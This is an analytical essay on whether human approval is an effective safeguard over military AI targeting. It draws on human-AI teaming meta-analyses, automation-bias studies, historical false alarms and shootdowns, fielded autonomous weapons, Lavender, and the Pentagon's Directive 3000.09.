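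The analysis combined different kinds of scores using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain. But they did worse, by 0.23, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. That gap was 0.27 on tasks that required choosing from a fixed set of options, as an officer does when approving or rejecting a target.

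A great deal depended on who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a single set of experiments:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
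| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. If so, the case for a human in the loop depends partly on the first premise. A reviewer who improves an AI system's decisions may start to make them worse as the system gets better at the task.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the searching and reading. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most studies didn't measure the AI alone.

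One reason for the shortfall may be that people are bad at combining machine advice with their own judgment. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, but they also treated them as independent of their own judgments, which can make a shared mistake look like confirmation.

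Average performance is a poor measure of an approval step, however, because it usually treats all errors alike. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. A reviewer who judges each target correctly 90% of the time would stop nine of the wrong strikes but also reject 99 of the 990 valid ones. The number of correct decisions would fall from 990 for the system alone to 900 with the reviewer, which a meta-analysis would count as a person making the machine worse. But if a missed valid strike counts as one unit of harm and a wrong strike as 100, the reviewer reduces the total harm from 1,000 units to 199.

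The finding that people make good AI systems perform worse shows that an approval step has a drawback, not that it is useless. It also shows that a military has to tell its reviewers how to weigh the two kinds of error, because reviewers who simply try to be right as often as possible should approve everything in this example.

### Reliable machines and tired reviewers

The same example suggests why a careful reviewer might stop being careful. Of the reviewer's 108 objections, 99 were mistaken. Commanders who see those numbers will probably press the reviewer to object less often, and the reviewer may well agree.

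According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that military operators likewise question a system less as it proves fast and consistent, and may eventually give its reasoning more weight than independent human analysis. Their essay offers no new data.

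The military experiments don't test whether people stay vigilant when errors are rare. In the airplane task, the advice was wrong about half the time. A targeting system with that error rate would never enter service, or would soon be withdrawn. The Australian cadets watched only 12 short clips. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies in the wider literature are also short, typically one session with a median of 30 trials. If a system errs once in 100 cases, most people who see 30 cases won't see an error.

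A person whose job is to review targets would see thousands of correct recommendations, often late in a long shift. The low rates of automation bias among cadets may not hold under those conditions. A better test would run for several weeks, using a system that is right 99% of the time and makes a few errors at unpredictable moments. It should also include cases where the software fails to flag something important, because evidence on omission errors in military settings is especially limited.

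### What officers say they would trust

Surveys record what officers say about AI rather than what they do with its advice. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The survey used a conjoint design, in which people rate hypothetical systems whose features vary at random so that researchers can estimate which features affect the ratings.

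Officers expressed more trust in AI for strategic decisions when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when a person kept some control and when there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko takes this as evidence that service members do not defer to machines uncritically. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) likewise reports that service members question the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent.

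Younger personnel may be no more credulous about AI than older personnel. Researchers often assume that cadets will trust AI in future wars, according to Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). But Kahn and colleagues summarize this research as finding that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how to use and oversee it.

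Behavior is hard to predict from what people say about AI. West Point cadets tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians tended to agree. Yet the cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from an algorithm as after advice from a human analyst. Participants' stated trust in AI also did not predict whether they followed its wrong advice.

Distrust doesn't guarantee a refusal either. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers' approval does not depend on trusting the system. This is a problem for the fourth premise. An officer can suspect that a recommendation is wrong and still sign it, perhaps because the commander is waiting or everyone else has agreed. Attitude surveys and solitary screen tasks don't measure how people act under such pressure.

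### Which remedies work?

Asking people to decide for themselves before they see the machine's answer is a promising and easy remedy. Every participant in the airplane experiments answered first, and the software then reminded them of that answer. This may be one reason so few cadets followed bad advice, but the experiments can't show how much it helped because no one saw the advice first. Researchers could find out by showing half of the participants the advice at the start. Until then, the cadets' results are weak evidence about systems that open with a recommendation and ask for approval. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, similarly found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently.

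Telling people how reliable a system is affects them, though not always for the better. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the text said that the adviser had been extensively tested. The "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the untested one, so the label was uninformative, although Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. Relying on such labels is sensible if they are usually true, but if a contractor or a commander exaggerates how well a system has been tested, people will accept more of its errors. In the larger survey, the label had little effect on people with low general trust in AI. The 2024 meta-analysis found that showing the AI's own confidence in each answer made no significant difference on average.

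In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI explanations had no significant effect, but their 2026 analysis found that AI with explanations improved on human performance by more than AI without them. Romeo and Conti warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Berger and colleagues offer a way to reconcile some of these findings. They rechecked the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found only ten with experiments that told participants the right answer after each case. When people received explanations but no such feedback, the human and machine together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people received both, the combination did better by 0.30. The second estimate is uncertain and could be zero, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else may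 explain the difference. Feedback could plausibly help, though, because an explanation sounds equally persuasive whether or not the system is right, and people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe.

This is a problem for targeting, because reviewers may never learn what was in a building. Explanations could then make them more comfortable with the system without making them better at catching its errors. The Israeli result, in which more detail made soldiers as willing to approve strikes proposed by software as strikes proposed by human officers, may reflect either effect.

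Training could supply the missing feedback. During an exercise, instructors know which targets are wrong and can tell each reviewer immediately. Kahn argues that militaries are unusually well placed to provide such training because they control how their people train and have decades of experience with automated systems. But general education about AI is probably not enough. After examining accidents and incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, airliners, and American air defenses, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) concluded in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. To show that a course works, a military would have to assign some people to it at random and test, ideally months later, whether they catch more errors than colleagues who did not take it.

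Dividing the work differently might help more than any of these. *AutoAnalysis* found that people and AI did better together when each handled separate parts of a task, though this too is a correlation, and the 2024 meta-analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. In the warehouse example, the software would search the imagery for buildings that resemble depots, while an analyst would find out who has been using this one lately. The analyst might then discover the food before anyone asks an officer to approve the strike.

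## Past false alarms and mistaken shootdowns

Wrong answers in those experiments would not have killed anyone. In a few real incidents, a person had the chance to stop a warning from leading to an irreversible act. People stopped the error in the nuclear cases, but the air defense crews did not, and nearly 300 people died.

### False attacks on NORAD's screens

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado, combines data from satellites and radars and warns other command centers of missile attacks. On November 9, 1979, its screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Test software had somehow sent a simulated attack to the live display. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the simulation had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles, so the display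 itself gave no sign that the attack was simulated.

Sensor data showed that the 1979 NORAD missile warning was false, according to a secret explanation by Defense Secretary Harold Brown that the White House aide William Odom forwarded for President Carter to read (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The command centers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, received some of this data directly. Within a minute, staff there noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Officers on a conference call judged the warning false in under six minutes. By then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had taken off, and so had the President's airborne command post, without him on board.

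Other accounts are less reassuring. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but the arms control advocate Daryl Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. A later posting by the National Security Archive states that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the alarm and had good access to the facts, but he was defending a system his own department ran.

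The next serious alarm, which Hart and Goldwater investigated for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), was less realistic. At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Staff phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing, but the duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and later a Pentagon screen showed an attack too. Within minutes, every center had concluded that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different centers were seeing different attacks.

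NORAD constantly sent the other centers a message to check that the lines worked. It had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip had turned some of the zeros into twos, and NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending.

People recognized the error quickly but were slow to stop reacting to it. The episode lasted about half an hour, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. On June 6, engineers deliberately reproduced the fault, and bomber crews started their engines again. The duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at *any* indication of an attack, which left little room for reassessment at that step. Afterwards, under most conditions, officers had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting the bombers. A declassified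 record at the National Security Archive also describes a secure telephone link that let staff override false computer warnings.

Starting the bombers' engines was reversible, and it made waiting safer because they could escape quickly if the attack was real.

Brown assured Carter that people reading the data left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken." The incidents support a weaker claim. People had also helped to create the problem, since the GAO's congressional audit, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, blamed poor management as well as inadequate computers. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same staff could have handled a real attack that began with false data. Nobody knew, and an enemy might have tried such an attack.

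### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. An alarm reported one American missile launch, then four more.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that sunlight caused the alarm. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and some high clouds above a missile base in Montana probably lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The reflection would have produced an infrared signal similar to the glare of rocket exhaust. The designers had chosen the satellite's viewing angle to reduce background sunlight, but this rare alignment increased it. This was a distribution shift in a system much older than today's AI.

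Petrov had less independent evidence than the Americans had in 1979. Soviet ground radars could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, which gave about 15 minutes of warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites, so for about the first 15 minutes no radar could have confirmed or ruled out an attack. Petrov checked for visual confirmation of the launches and decided the alarm was false. He believed the United States would start a war only with a massive strike, not with five missiles.

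Petrov's reassessment is the best historical example of what defenders of the human in the loop have in mind. The warning system could report a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch, but Petrov also considered that the alarm might be false.

His reasoning was less reliable than the outcome suggests, though. If the fault had shown hundreds of missiles, as the NORAD test software did, he would have concluded by the same rule that the attack was real. He would also have dismissed a real launch of a few missiles if it had been accidental or unauthorized.

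There were also safeguards after Petrov. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that Soviet plans did not rely on launching missiles on a warning alone. An alarm would have gone to the General Staff, probably after other command centers had evaluated it. The duty officer there would then have called the political and military leaders, who could have issued a "preliminary command." This command would have made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but was not itself an order to launch. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, several other people could still have corrected him, although a false confirmation during such a tense autumn could have been very dangerous.

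### The Vincennes had the right data

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner, killing about 290 people.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from the data tapes of Aegis, the ship's combat system. Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly throughout. The plane climbed steadily to 13,500 feet, inside its assigned air corridor, and sent a type of transponder code that any aircraft can use. The crew nevertheless believed a fighter was diving toward them.

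The mistake began when an operator checking transponder codes left his equipment pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The equipment probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The signal's code matched one that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague added that label to the large display in front of the captain, Will Rogers. When an officer jumped up and said that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning.

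In the last minute, another crew member began reporting, and eventually shouting, that the plane was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Rogers's adviser on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him, and the large display could not show altitude. As an explanation, Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit that expectation.

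Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He was not reckless. He had announced that he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held off until the plane was about half that distance away. His crew had repeatedly radioed warnings, which the airline pilot was probably too busy to hear. The captain of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, but it was not flying toward his ship and he was not in a gunfight.

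Kahn and colleagues cite the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion, stating that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. The Navy's inquiry does not support that account. In his endorsement of the findings, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft." It supplied accurate data on altitude, speed and transponder codes, which the crew misread or ignored, but it gave no identification for them to reject. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often people reject correct advice, which the experiments tried to measure. A crew member had also wrongly labeled the aircraft an F-14, and Aegis displayed that label to the crew.

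The statement is partly right. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal." Crowe thought this report probably did not decide the outcome. He wrote that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile," and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

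If Crowe was right, the crew's assumption about unidentified aircraft contributed more to the shootdown than any misread screen. Airlines had scheduled ten civilian flights from Bandar Abbas that day, so the aircraft could plausibly have been an airliner. But Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late, and the crew's timetable did not show the delay.

### The Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification

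On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had misclassified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew checked for an identification signal and received none, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They fired because they believed a missile was coming for them.

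The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given it a wider view of the airspace, and its crew had trained to recognize generic threats rather than false alarms. They had about one minute to decide. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

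On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system again misclassified an aircraft as a missile. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later observed that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

These are much clearer examples of automation bias than the *Vincennes* is of algorithm aversion. The crews could have considered an important fact that the software did not use, which was that Iraq's air force was not flying, so almost anything in the sky that looked like an aircraft was friendly. The type of missile the first crew feared is normally launched from an aircraft, so an attack with one was unlikely. But a crew with one minute and no information about the wider situation would have struggled to work this out.

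### The wrong location in Afghanistan

In 2009, Ramos gave a mistaken order to fire. No warning computer was involved, but he uses the incident to argue that people must keep making such decisions. He writes that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and that soldiers use context and behavior to tell which.

Soldiers can do this, but the leader on the ridge did not. He was trained and had air support, radio contact and elite troops, yet he misjudged the situation. His radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team all indicated an enemy, but if each report made the next observer more likely to see one, the three sources together may have been little better evidence than a single source. Something similar may have happened on the *Vincennes*, where three other crew members supported the false report of a descent and investigators could not tell whether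 they had reached that view independently.

Software that received only those reports would probably have made the same mistake, so the incident does not show that people judge better or worse than machines. His account supports a separate argument for human control, because he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. Armed forces may reasonably want a person to answer for a lethal decision, although being answerable did not make this decision correct.

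### Why some people caught the error

| Incident | Independent evidence | What people expected | Time to decide | Was waiting safe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | Direct sensor data, which staff checked | Frequent false detections | Minutes | Yes, briefly |
| Petrov, 1983 | Little until radars could see | A real attack would be massive | About 15 minutes before radar could help | Yes, under Soviet plans |
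| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Correct altitude on consoles, which key people did not check | An Iranian attack | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Not if the plane was hostile |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Very little | Missile attacks | About 1 minute | Not if the missile was real |
| Ramos, 2009 | Several reports, perhaps not independent | An approaching enemy | Unknown | Not if the enemy was there |

Access to independent data mattered more than time in the 1979 and *Vincennes* cases. Staff noticed the anomalies of November 1979 in under a minute because people in separate command centers had their own data and a procedure for comparing it. Rogers had more than three minutes, and reading an altitude takes a second or two, but the *Vincennes* crew were listening to one another over the same crowded voice circuit. One minute may well have been too short for the Patriot crew, who had nothing useful to look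 at.

Expectations probably mattered more. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the American centers held 147 conferences, about two a week, on detections that might have threatened North America. None of the detections was an attack. The crew of the *Vincennes* had received warnings of possible Iranian action over the July 4 weekend and knew that an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the *Stark*, the year before.

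A rough calculation shows how much a crisis can change the odds that an alarm is real. Serious alarms, the kind that brought senior officers into a conference, occurred between two and three times a year. Suppose there are 2.5 such false alarms a year and one real attack every 100 years on average. The chance that an alarm is real is then 0.01 ÷ 2.51, or 0.4%. If a crisis raises the expected rate of attack to one a year, the chance is 1 ÷ 3.5, or 29%. These attack rates are invented, but they show why staff who rightly dismissed an alarm in peacetime would have much more reason to believe an identical one in a crisis. Scott Sagan criticized official optimism on similar grounds. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that if the false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension, officers might have launched bombers "or worse."

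The danger of waiting had a similar effect. If the threat was real, Rogers and the Patriot crew would immediately risk the lives of everyone around them by doubting the machine, while Petrov and the NORAD staff faced no such immediate risk. The two groups may therefore have been equally good at reassessment, even though they behaved very differently.

### What the survivors can tell us

These cases can't give a reliable rate at which humans catch false alarms. The American centers held four serious threat conferences in 1979 and 1980, and Petrov's alarm makes five cases, all of which people judged correctly. Even if we treat the five as independent and alike, that record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of misjudging each alarm as high as 45%. The record is also biased toward successes, because a misjudged alarm could have started a war that might have left nobody to study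 it.

The record of air defense decisions has the opposite bias, because mistaken shootdowns leave wreckage and lead to inquiries, while correct decisions to hold fire are rarely documented. The judgment of the *Sides*'s captain is known only because another ship fired. Comparing famous nuclear successes with famous air defense failures therefore exaggerates the difference between the two jobs, although the reasons in the table suggest that some of the difference is real.

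Some of the most vivid evidence depends on memory. In a 1996 memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates retold a story from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, called again to say 2,200, and finally reported a false alarm one minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the President. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979. Kimball places it on June 3, 1980, which fits the hour much better, but Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits 1979. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a call Odom himself had about a false missile launch off Oregon. Brzezinski or Gates may have merged several nights into one.

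The Soviet record is even thinner. Podvig writes that documents on such accidents are "virtually nonexistent" and that most of the information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Accounts differ even on what Petrov did. Forden, Podvig and a co-author wrote in 2000 that Petrov took no action, but Podvig now writes that he reported the alarm as false to a higher command center. Petrov's reasons come from his own later account, given after investigators had, he believed, tried to make him a scapegoat. That account may be true, but it is weak evidence of what he was thinking at the time. The *Vincennes* tapes are far better evidence, and they showed that several honest witnesses remembered the plane's altitude incorrectly. One crew member's figure of 7,800 feet was the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

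The machines in these incidents were also much simpler than current AI, which could make human review either easier or harder. Software could now compare a crew member's report with the sensor data and flag when a plane reported as descending is actually climbing. Crowe proposed a simpler version in 1988, a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. But the June 1980 fault was easy to spot because it produced nonsense, and a system that merges every sensor into one fluent assessment is more likely to produce plausible errors, like the 1979 simulation. Current commitments to keep a person in nuclear launch decisions will help much less if that person has only the assessment and no separate data to check it against.

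## Between human approval and automation: fielded systems and official rules

A Patriot crew can set its system to fire at missiles automatically or to wait for an operator, so the same battery can switch between having a person on the loop and in the loop. These labels are therefore of little use in describing a particular weapon. It is more useful to know what the person decides, how long before the strike they decide it, and what can change afterwards without anyone making a new decision. The times in this table are rough.

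| System | What the person decides | How long before the strike | What can change without a new decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air defense in automatic mode | When to switch the mode on | Minutes or hours | What flies into range, and how the software classifies it |
| Sentry gun | Each shot, or only when to switch on automatic firing | Seconds, or hours | Who walks into view |
| Radar-hunting drone | Where to send it and what type of target to seek | Minutes or hours | Which radar is on, and who is near it |
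| Drone that homes in after losing contact | Which vehicle or position to hit | Seconds or minutes | Who is near the target, and whether it is still a threat |
| Software that lists targets | Whether to approve a person or building | Minutes or days | Where the person is, or what the building is for |

### Air defenses in automatic mode

Many US warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for close defense. In automatic mode, it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and opens fire by itself. The crew decide when to turn this mode on, and they can stop the gun.

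During the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship USS *Missouri*, a few miles away, released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses enemy missiles. The gun fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. No one had chosen to fire towards a friendly ship; the *Jarrett*'s crew had only decided to defend against missiles. A supervisor could have prevented a second burst but probably had no time to prevent the first.

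An operator who switches on automatic mode is in effect predicting what will come into range while it is on. At sea, the prediction is often fairly safe, because few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at missile speed. It was less safe in 2003, when the Patriot system's criteria for identifying a missile were too broad and a British jet also met them.

### Sentry guns and loitering munitions

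South Korea has tested a sentry gun called the SGR-A1 along its border with North Korea. The gun detects people with cameras and heat sensors. Its maker has said that an operator must approve each shot, though some press reports have described an automatic mode as well. An operator who approves each shot can see that the figure on the screen is a child or has raised both hands. In automatic mode, a person might make the last decision hours before anyone walks into view, on the assumption that whoever appears will be an enemy, which would be wrong if a defector crossed.

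Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into. It has been able to detect and destroy radars by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Its operators choose the area and the type of target. If the enemy parks a radar truck beside a hospital after the launch, the Harpy's radar sensor cannot detect the hospital.

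Sometimes only an instruction to the crew keeps a person in the loop. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones, which can recognize and track targets themselves, as having an operator "on the loop." But in 2023 its chief executive said that the operator had to make the final decision on each target. A commander could presumably change that rule overnight, and the drone would look the same to an outsider.

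Even after a strike, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a person or a machine chose the target. A 2021 UN report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to their operators. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

### Drones that lose contact with their operators

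Drones in Ukraine have become more autonomous mainly because of jamming. When a jammer cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, onboard software can steer the drone through the rest of the attack. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could also pursue a selected target after losing contact. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight and pick out targets even without a signal.

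If a drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour loses its link 500 meters from a truck that the operator has selected, it will hit the truck 18 seconds later. A civilian could walk up to the truck in that time, and the operator could not stop the strike. A gun crew cannot stop an artillery shell after firing it either, but the crew is still considered in the loop.

Human approval is a much weaker safeguard if the drone is allowed to look for another target. Just Security describes a swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters during the 20 minutes before the swarm arrives. A tank moving at 30 kilometers per hour could by then be anywhere within 10 kilometers of where it started, an area of about 314 square kilometers. Other tanks in that area might belong to friendly forces or have crews who are trying to surrender. The commander approved an attack on one formation,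 and it is unclear whether that approval covers a search of the whole area.

A few reports describe drones that can choose and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence has said that a Russian drone, the V2U, can do this. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) relays an unconfirmed report that a small swarm did so near the Ukrainian town of Chasiv Yar in 2024. Kyiv denies fielding such systems. Both sides have reasons to exaggerate or conceal what their drones can do, so these reports are weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

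### Lavender and the lists of targets

Software that lists targets can create far more work for the person who approves them. Israeli forces went from finding 10 targets in ten days to 100 in the same time, according to The Cipher Brief. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System also helped select targets and weapons in the Iran war.

The best-known dispute is about Lavender, an Israeli system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing interviews with six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had at one point marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender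 as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

An earlier decision about Lavender may have mattered more than the 20-second reviews that many accounts, including Wondrasek's, emphasize. According to the officers, about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the system's choices and found that about 90% were correct. The army then let officers act on the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. The length of the list also depended on how high a score the army required, so commanders could get more targets by accepting weaker evidence.

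In December 2024, the New York Times reported that commanders had issued an order on the first day of the war allowing officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. Unlike the 10% figure, which concerns people wrongly taken for militants, this limit concerns expected harm to bystanders. In both cases, senior people had accepted a high level of harm before any reviewer looked at a name. In the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile, they had put a low value on L, the harm from a wrong strike.

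The two explanations are compatible, and 20 seconds is too short to investigate anyone. But a reviewer who checks only whether the target is male will catch only the errors in which the software has picked a woman, even with an hour to decide. More time would have helped only if the army had also given reviewers the underlying evidence and wanted them to reject weak cases.

An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, warns of a similar problem in Australia, where commanders may have ninety seconds to judge recommendations that they "cannot fully audit." It adds that the country's March 2026 policy on military AI sets out principles but no operational standard for such decisions.

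### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. It also sets out how the Pentagon can approve fully autonomous weapons.

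In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That misstates the directive, though it may be closer to the truth about offensive weapons in practice. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no official statement that it hadn't.

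American officials deliberately left the standard open. In 2016, the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of human judgment depends on the circumstances. This is reasonable, since a ship under missile attack and a team planning a strike on a warehouse need different rules. But it also means almost any arrangement can meet the standard if a senior official considers it appropriate.

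The directive relies mainly on checks made long before a strike. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and a similar group must approve them again before troops use them. These officials must confirm, among other things, that the weapon has been tested in realistic conditions and that somebody will watch for changes in its data or surroundings, which is a safeguard against distribution shift. A weapon must also stop or consult its operator if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. That rule would help with the scattered tanks but not with a warehouse that now stores food, because the warehouse has not moved.

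Some weapons are exempt from senior review, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The defensive exemption covers only "materiel" targets, such as missiles and drones, so it does not extend to a sentry gun that shoots at people. Even so, software can mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot's did. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers, which AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

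A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and so avoids the review, if an operator chooses an individual target or a "specific target group," such as a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. The Harpy is autonomous by this definition because its operators choose only a type of target. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may still find the targets, rank them and decide when to fire, provided that the operator keeps control over which ones to attack. An officer who approves a machine's suggestions after a glance would apparently meet this condition.

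The biggest gap is that the directive doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons. It would not require a review of software like Lavender, or of a program that recommends bombing the food warehouse. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that runs from detection to strike as a weapon system. The rules would then cover the stage where the warehouse error happens, but reviewers would have to work out how to test a network of programs that changes every few weeks.

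### The missing revision

In The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5 to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline was September 3, but no revised version appears to be public as of early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the revision without releasing it, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules on human judgment have changed.

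The memorandum hints at what a revision might contain. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A person on the loop could satisfy that definition, but so could someone who corrects the system after its first wrong strike, which is too late if the failure is irrecoverable.

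The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and intends to send the president its choice of commander by January 7 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons.

The Pentagon has also revised its targeting manual, JP 3-60, without publishing the new version. The public version dates from 2018. According to Wondrasek, who relies on a Bloomberg report of June 25, officials approved a new version in April 2026 that includes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight.

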